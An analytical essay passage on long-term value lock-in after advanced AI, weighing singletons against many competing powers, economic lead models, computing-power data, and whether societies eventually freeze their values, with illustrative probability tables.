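Random collapse would be less likely if agents made fewer mistakes. In the population of twenty whose norm costs 3, cutting each agent's chance of breaking the norm from 5% to 0.5% a year would raise the average wait before collapse from 350,000 years to about 20 trillion years. Error correction and faithful AI successors might reduce that chance much further.

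But agents that run on copies of the same model also share its blind spots. If one of them made a serious mistake, the rest would make it too, so a norm upheld by a million of them would last only until the first such mistake.

A norm's survival also depends on why agents comply. Some might value the norm for its own sake. If their values never changed, the norm could last without punishment as long as those agents kept their share of power. Others might comply only because they feared the rest, as in Akerlof's model. Fixing their values would then preserve their wish to be rid of the norm. They would need only one successful pledge to abandon it together, and they would have millions of years to arrange one. AI agents that could prove they would keep a promise might do this more easily than the Chinese parents who pledged to give up footbinding.

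Immortality has mixed effects on whether norms last. New generations bring new ideas, which can weaken a norm, but they also grow up without knowing that people ever lived differently. Immortal agents that remembered the time before a norm would be harder to trap with false beliefs about what would happen if they broke it.

Dissenters might also be immortal. The agents that overturned conventions in the experiments succeeded because they never changed their minds. A permanent minority too small to convert the rest might coexist with the norm indefinitely, but if it grew in numbers or wealth, it could eventually pass the tipping point. To preserve the norm, the majority would have to prevent that growth, which might take more than disapproval.

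Punishment works only on people who cannot escape it. An outcaste in a village depends on neighbours for work, trade and marriage. A group that could leave for another star and support itself there would lose little if everyone at home refused to deal with it. Unless someone could stop the group from leaving, a norm enforced this way would hold only among those who stayed.

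## How likely is hard freezing compared with partial, revisable entrenchment?

Partial entrenchment is probably more likely than hard freezing because it requires less. A value can have a lasting advantage simply because its supporters are rich or a law that protects it is hard to repeal. To freeze the value, somebody also has to close every ordinary route to revision and keep those routes closed for a very long time. The difference in likelihood depends heavily on whether freezing requires a central enforcer.

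### What the requirement does to the odds

Values could freeze in a world with a singleton or in a world without one, so the total probability is

P(freeze) = P(singleton) × P(freeze given singleton) + P(no singleton) × P(freeze given no singleton).

If freezing strictly requires a singleton, the chance of freezing without one is zero. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a singleton will arise and a 50% chance that it will then freeze its values. The total chance of freezing is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If values also had a 20% chance of freezing in a world of many powers, that would add 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points, for a total of 32%.

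These numbers are only illustrative, but they show who should care most about the requirement.

| Chance of a singleton | Chance of freezing if it requires a singleton | Chance of freezing if many powers could also manage it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 23% |
| 40% | 20% | 32% |
| 80% | 40% | 44% |

If permanent lock-in requires a singleton or central enforcer, the risk of it mostly disappears for someone who expects many powers to survive, but changes little for someone who is nearly sure that one power will take over.

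A singleton requirement would also change how likely freezing is compared with partial entrenchment. Suppose a singleton would freeze its values 50% of the time, partly entrench them 40% of the time, and leave no lasting mark 10% of the time, while the figures for a world of many powers are 20%, 50% and 30%. If freezing requires a singleton, the 20% of multipolar worlds that would have frozen might end up partly entrenched instead.

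| Outcome | If many powers can freeze values | If only a singleton can |
|---|---|---|
| Hard freezing | 32% | 20% |
| Partial entrenchment | 46% | 58% |
| Neither | 22% | 22% |

Partial entrenchment goes from about one and a half times as likely as freezing to almost three times as likely.

The formula requires a consistent definition of a singleton. An AI system that several rivals build to enforce a treaty could count as a singleton or as an arrangement among many powers. The total is the same either way, provided the treaty is counted only once. Neither choice shows that freezing needs no enforcer, since the AI system enforces the treaty.

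### The chance that nobody chooses

A world without an enforcer can freeze costly values only if something else holds competition back. Assadi uses the three possible restraints on competition to calculate a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

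If the three probabilities are 60%, 70% and 50%, the bound is 21%. Assadi adds that the bound should be lower if humanity might go extinct, or lose control to AI, before competition has time to work. With a 10% chance of that, it falls to about 19%.

Assadi doesn't argue for any particular numbers, but uses the formula to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility. To get the bound below 1%, they would have to be 99% sure of one of the restraints, or about 79% sure of each one even if the previous ones had failed to appear.

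The bound assumes that competition always decides the future when all three restraints are missing, which could be wrong. For example, if AI agents competed equally well whatever their owners valued, competition wouldn't favor any values over others. If competition decided the future in only 80% of worlds without any of the restraints, the 21% would fall to about 17%.

By the same numbers, values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage could freeze at most 65% of the time without a world government, because coordination or defence would hold competition back only that often (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65). If the chance of freezing among many powers is 20%, as guessed earlier, nearly a third of the worlds where competition is held back would freeze. In the rest, the powers would be free to choose their values but would keep revising them, or would try to freeze them and fail.

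### Why the number of powers matters

Suppose ten independent blocs all deny digital minds any moral standing, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning this position in any year. Each bloc then has a 37% chance of keeping it for a million years. The chance that all ten keep it that long is about 1 in 22,000, so at least one will almost certainly abandon it, but the chance that all ten abandon it is only about 1%.

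| Number of blocs | Chance that all keep the value for a million years | Chance that at least one keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99% |

When there are many powers, a value is harder to freeze everywhere but more likely to survive somewhere. For an even chance of a universal freeze, each of ten blocs would have to keep its yearly risk of abandoning the value below about 1 in 14 million, a tenth of the limit for a single world government.

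If the blocs are equally large, the value will govern 37% of the world on average, however many blocs there are. With one bloc, it has a 37% chance of governing everything and a 63% chance of governing nothing. With ten, it will usually govern three or four of them. Someone who most fears a universal mistake should therefore prefer many blocs, but having many is more worrying for someone who most fears that terrible treatment of digital minds will continue anywhere.

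The calculation assumes that the blocs change independently and that none of them conquers or persuades another. If all ten used the same AI system to interpret their laws, one flaw in it could change them all at once, and they would behave more like a single bloc. The calculation also assumes that a bloc never returns to a position it has abandoned. If blocs could change back, the value would be even harder to eliminate.

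People who agree on the facts can still give very different estimates of how likely freezing is, because they may be answering different questions. One may be asking whether the same values will hold everywhere for a million years, and another whether some large territory will keep its values for that long.

### Could a small lead become permanent?

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects one country, or one coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than all the others. He reasons that AI systems may improve AI so quickly that growth keeps accelerating, a process called an intelligence explosion. Even a small early lead could then become a decisive advantage. He thinks a country that gained such an advantage would probably act to protect it.

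Tom Davidson examines an economic version of this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

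*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* is the strength of the feedback. Suppose that two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and that *k* is 0.0005 a year, so they initially grow by 3% and 2%.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
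| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In the equation, the larger country's output becomes infinite a few months later. That is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then, and the size of the final gap would depend on when it slowed. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could combine and outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. The United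 States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. But if economies could double in a year, or even in a week, the leader would soon recover. It might also avoid the loss by threatening to cut off trade and negotiating better terms.

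Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover each new technology, while the others can buy it, steal it or take it apart. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete for foreign customers, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A German factory might use American AI to make advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

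A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder because, once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the important secrets and no human spies will be able to join the project. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. This is a reasonable answer to worries about leaks, but it doesn't address the risk that customers will take apart the products they buy.

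Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would. Space could make an economic lead permanent, since a country that was temporarily ahead could claim most of the Sun's energy.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, used simulations to explore when an early lead in AGI would keep growing. It modelled 4,000 contests between a leader and a follower under different assumptions. The leader's initial advantage lasted between three months and two years. In about 20% of the contests, the two economies tended to converge. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the initial advantage and how quickly investment could respond, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

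These percentages depend heavily on one assumption and are not forecasts. A technology lead in the model either fades or compounds, at a rate that Sytsma drew uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5 a year. More than 60% of that range is positive, so most leads compounded by construction. Such leads accounted for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model also leaves out alliances and military responses.

The simulations are more informative about timing. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower responded only after the leader had become five times richer. The strongest response, which slowed both the leader's research and its access to hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases where the technology lead was self-reinforcing, compared with 93% of other cases. If an intelligence explosion occurs, rivals may therefore have little time to prevent one power from dominating.

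Even a hundredfold advantage in income would not necessarily create a singleton. As Assadi points out, a coalition with only 5% of world output might have great influence over the other 95% if it had nuclear weapons. The leader would also need a defence against those weapons or some other way to make its rivals submit.

### Coups and world government

A small group might take over the leading country and make the coordinated effort that Davidson thinks an elected government might not. With obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy, the group could block sales abroad even when its own citizens lost money. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson warns that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented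 degree.

A coup doesn't produce a singleton unless the captured country goes on to dominate the world. But it could increase both the chance of a singleton and the chance that the singleton freezes its values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that some developments that concentrate power also help the powerful lock in their views. Governments already use AI for video surveillance, and researchers are testing it for lie detection.

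The 50% chance that a singleton freezes its values may therefore be an average of very different cases. For example, the average would be 50% if half of all singletons arose through coups or conquest and froze their values 80% of the time, while the other half arose by agreement and froze theirs 20% of the time. In that case, preventing coups would reduce the risk of freezing much more than preventing world government in general.

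Several theories of international relations predict a peaceful route to global institutions. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, argue that some world system of governance will probably emerge within a few centuries if humanity survives. They draw on three traditions:

- Some realists, who emphasise the struggle for security, argue that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority.
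- The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this recognition. He considers a world state inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years.
- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to bind countries together until war between them is practically impossible.

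Jebari and Adler cite the growth of international institutions and trade as evidence that the change may come fairly soon. Trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer disagrees, arguing that states will not peacefully submit to institutions that stronger states can use against them, and that oceans make it too hard for one state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that modern weapons have made oceans much less of a barrier.

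Even if they are right, this is weak evidence that a central enforcer will emerge. Their definition covers both a world state with a monopoly on force and a union of states like the EU. One of the realists they discuss, Daniel Deudney, wants separate authorities to share control of nuclear weapons so that no single centre can take charge. Their paper is also about reducing the risk of extinction, and a world system that lasted a thousand years could greatly reduce that risk without permanently locking in any values.

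History gives reasons both to expect a world state and to doubt that one will form. Assadi notes that political units have tended to grow, from bands of foragers to superpowers, but that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Predicting which power might do so is even harder than predicting whether one will. In the year 600, someone predicting who would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

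### Who has the computing power?

Recent data make American dominance look more plausible than Chinese dominance. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

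The gap may grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling memory would help but probably wouldn't close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could make in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

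Smuggling also shows how hard it is to stop technology from spreading. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. If the United States can't keep physical chips out of China, it may also struggle to contain software and ideas.

The leading American developers are in a close race, which makes it less likely that a single company will take over. The largest stocks of chips also belong to several owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But competition between companies would not protect other countries if the American government, or a group that had seized it, took control of all the companies.

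Computing power is only one source of strength, so a seven-to-one advantage in chips does not mean an equal advantage in war. China also has nuclear weapons and a great deal of industry. The data are a reason to take the possibility of one dominant country seriously, but they don't show that it is more likely than not, and they provide very little evidence about whether its dominance would last for a million years.

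### Can partial entrenchment grow into freezing?

Values that are only partly entrenched at first might become frozen later. Under MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", each secure period lets a government prepare another that lasts twice as long. If the first lasted ten years, seventeen such periods would keep the government in power for 1.3 million years. Its chance of lasting that long depends on how the risk of failure changes from one period to the next.

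| Risk of failure in each period | Chance of surviving all seventeen periods |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% |
| 5% every time | 42% |
| 1% every time | 84% |
| 10% at first, then half the previous risk each time | 81% |

The periods must get longer for the government to last. If each lasted only ten years, a million years would contain 100,000 of them, and even with a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure in each period, the government would almost certainly fall.

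A government with the same risk of falling in every period would also fall eventually, even if each period were twice as long as the one before. To have a chance of lasting forever, it would have to keep reducing the risk per period fast enough for the sum of those risks to stay finite, as in the last row of the table.

In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give some reasons to think a government could do this. The government could spread the cost over time and learn to build more stable AI systems as it went. Some of the largest expenses, such as setting up a way to enforce international agreements or check the AI systems that run the government, might be largely fixed. Once the government had paid them, it might be able to buy much more stability cheaply. But they admit that other costs might rise.

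Leaders would also have strong reasons to try. MacAskill notes that people who could live indefinitely would benefit personally from staying in power, even if they had no ideology to protect. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI made wars and political upheavals happen much faster, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to survive for a normal lifetime.

There is plenty of historical evidence that people want to entrench their values. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. There is much less evidence that those who seek entrenchment can stay in control. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Advanced AI might change this, but past attempts at entrenchment don't show that each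 success makes the next one easier.

A government can also secure its power indefinitely without freezing its values. For example, a ruling council could stay in power for a million years but reconsider the rights of digital minds every century. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that first makes society stable and then reflects for hundreds of years, becoming less and less likely to change its mind. Whether this leads to hard freezing depends on whether the group remains willing to consider new arguments.

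### Would every society freeze eventually?

Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability of avoiding every stable state for 100,000 years is about 0.005%.

Karnofsky similarly argues that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, and a few years of support could be enough to make lock-in permanent. Software minds might also run much faster than human brains, so a lot of history could happen in a short time.

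Both arguments assume that societies rarely or never leave a frozen state. If a society enters one with probability *h* each year and leaves it with probability *u* each year, then in the long run it will spend a share *h*/(*h* + *u*) of its time frozen. The following figures assume that *h* is 1 in 10,000.

| Yearly chance of escape | Share of time in the frozen state |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
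| 1 in a million | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

A state that people escape after an average of a thousand years is not really frozen. The argument therefore depends on states that are almost impossible to leave, and people dispute whether anyone can create one.

The chance of entering a frozen state might also fall over time. If it were 1% in the first century and then halved every century, the total chance of ever entering one would be only about 2%. A society could reduce the chance by guarding against coups and forbidding irreversible laws. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society that had made frozen states permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself. This is a fair reply, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because a society that had permanently protected its ability to change its values would then count as stable.

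Hard freezing is also only one of several possible permanent outcomes. Suppose that each year a society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing its values and a 3 in 10,000 chance of permanently securing its ability to revise them. It will almost certainly do one or the other within 100,000 years, but the chance that it freezes its values is only about 25%. If extinction were also possible, that chance would be lower. The argument is therefore good evidence that something important will stabilise if civilisation lasts long enough, but it doesn't show that hard freezing is more likely than secure openness.

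### What do published judgements measure?

MacAskill has the best-known estimate, which is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he expects it to be considerably clearer by 2100 how good the future will be. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover.

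A one-third fall in expected variance is different from a one-in-three chance that values will freeze. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal probability. The expected variance would fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and would otherwise settle nothing. It would fall by the same amount if this century were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. Hard freezing could produce the first pattern, and partial entrenchment could produce the second.

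MacAskill's estimate also depends on when AGI arrives. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Someone who expects AGI later, or doubts that it would cause explosive growth, should expect less of the future to be settled this century.

Other published numbers measure different things. Caplan's 5% is for a world tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years, which is far too short for lock-in. The estimates by Finnveden and colleagues concern only whether lock-in is feasible. Wendt's 200 years is a guess about when a world state will form. Multiplying these numbers would not give the probability of hard freezing.

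Karnofsky gives reasons on both sides but no probability. Technology could remove the obstacles that defeated past rulers, and it could also change what governments want. Most governments today try to improve society rather than preserve it, but more of them might decide to keep what they had as opportunities for improvement ran out.

His main doubt is still about military competition, and he distinguishes three possible futures. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, military competition continues but has predictable results, because the most ambitious and aggressive beings fill the galaxy. In the third, the future remains open, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the other two. He treats the three as equally likely in an example, but only to show why this century would matter if it determined which one happened. He says he is far from confident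 about any of this.

In his second future, no ruler chooses the values that prevail, yet they might be as permanent as a dictator's constitution. This makes it harder to compare freezing with openness, because a low probability of deliberate freezing doesn't imply a high probability that values will stay open to revision.

### Are competing states already locked in?

Some people argue that the world is already locked in to competition between states. A country that disarmed alone might be conquered, and no powerful country will willingly hand its power to a world body. States therefore keep developing dangerous weapons, even though nearly everyone would be safer if they all stopped. On this view, a world government might free people from a bad arrangement that already exists, rather than introduce lock-in to an open world.

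Competition between states fits Finnveden and colleagues' broader definition of lock-in only if it is very likely to last, and the evidence for that is weak. Wendt expects a world state within about two centuries, and MacAskill expects one country or coalition to pull far ahead after AGI. If either is right, the present system will end fairly soon. States have also cooperated when competition threatened them all. Assadi's example is the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

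The present system is better described as partial entrenchment than as hard freezing, because no single state can change it but all of them could do so together. It also leaves many values open to change. Countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote while continuing to compete with one another.

If states divided up space and defence then became much easier than attack, their independence might last indefinitely. If competition continued without strong defences, it might gradually eliminate every value that put its holders at a disadvantage. People who oppose world government because it could lock in bad values should also count these risks of a world without one. But a world government could fix one detailed set of values everywhere, including rules that no competing state would have a reason to adopt.
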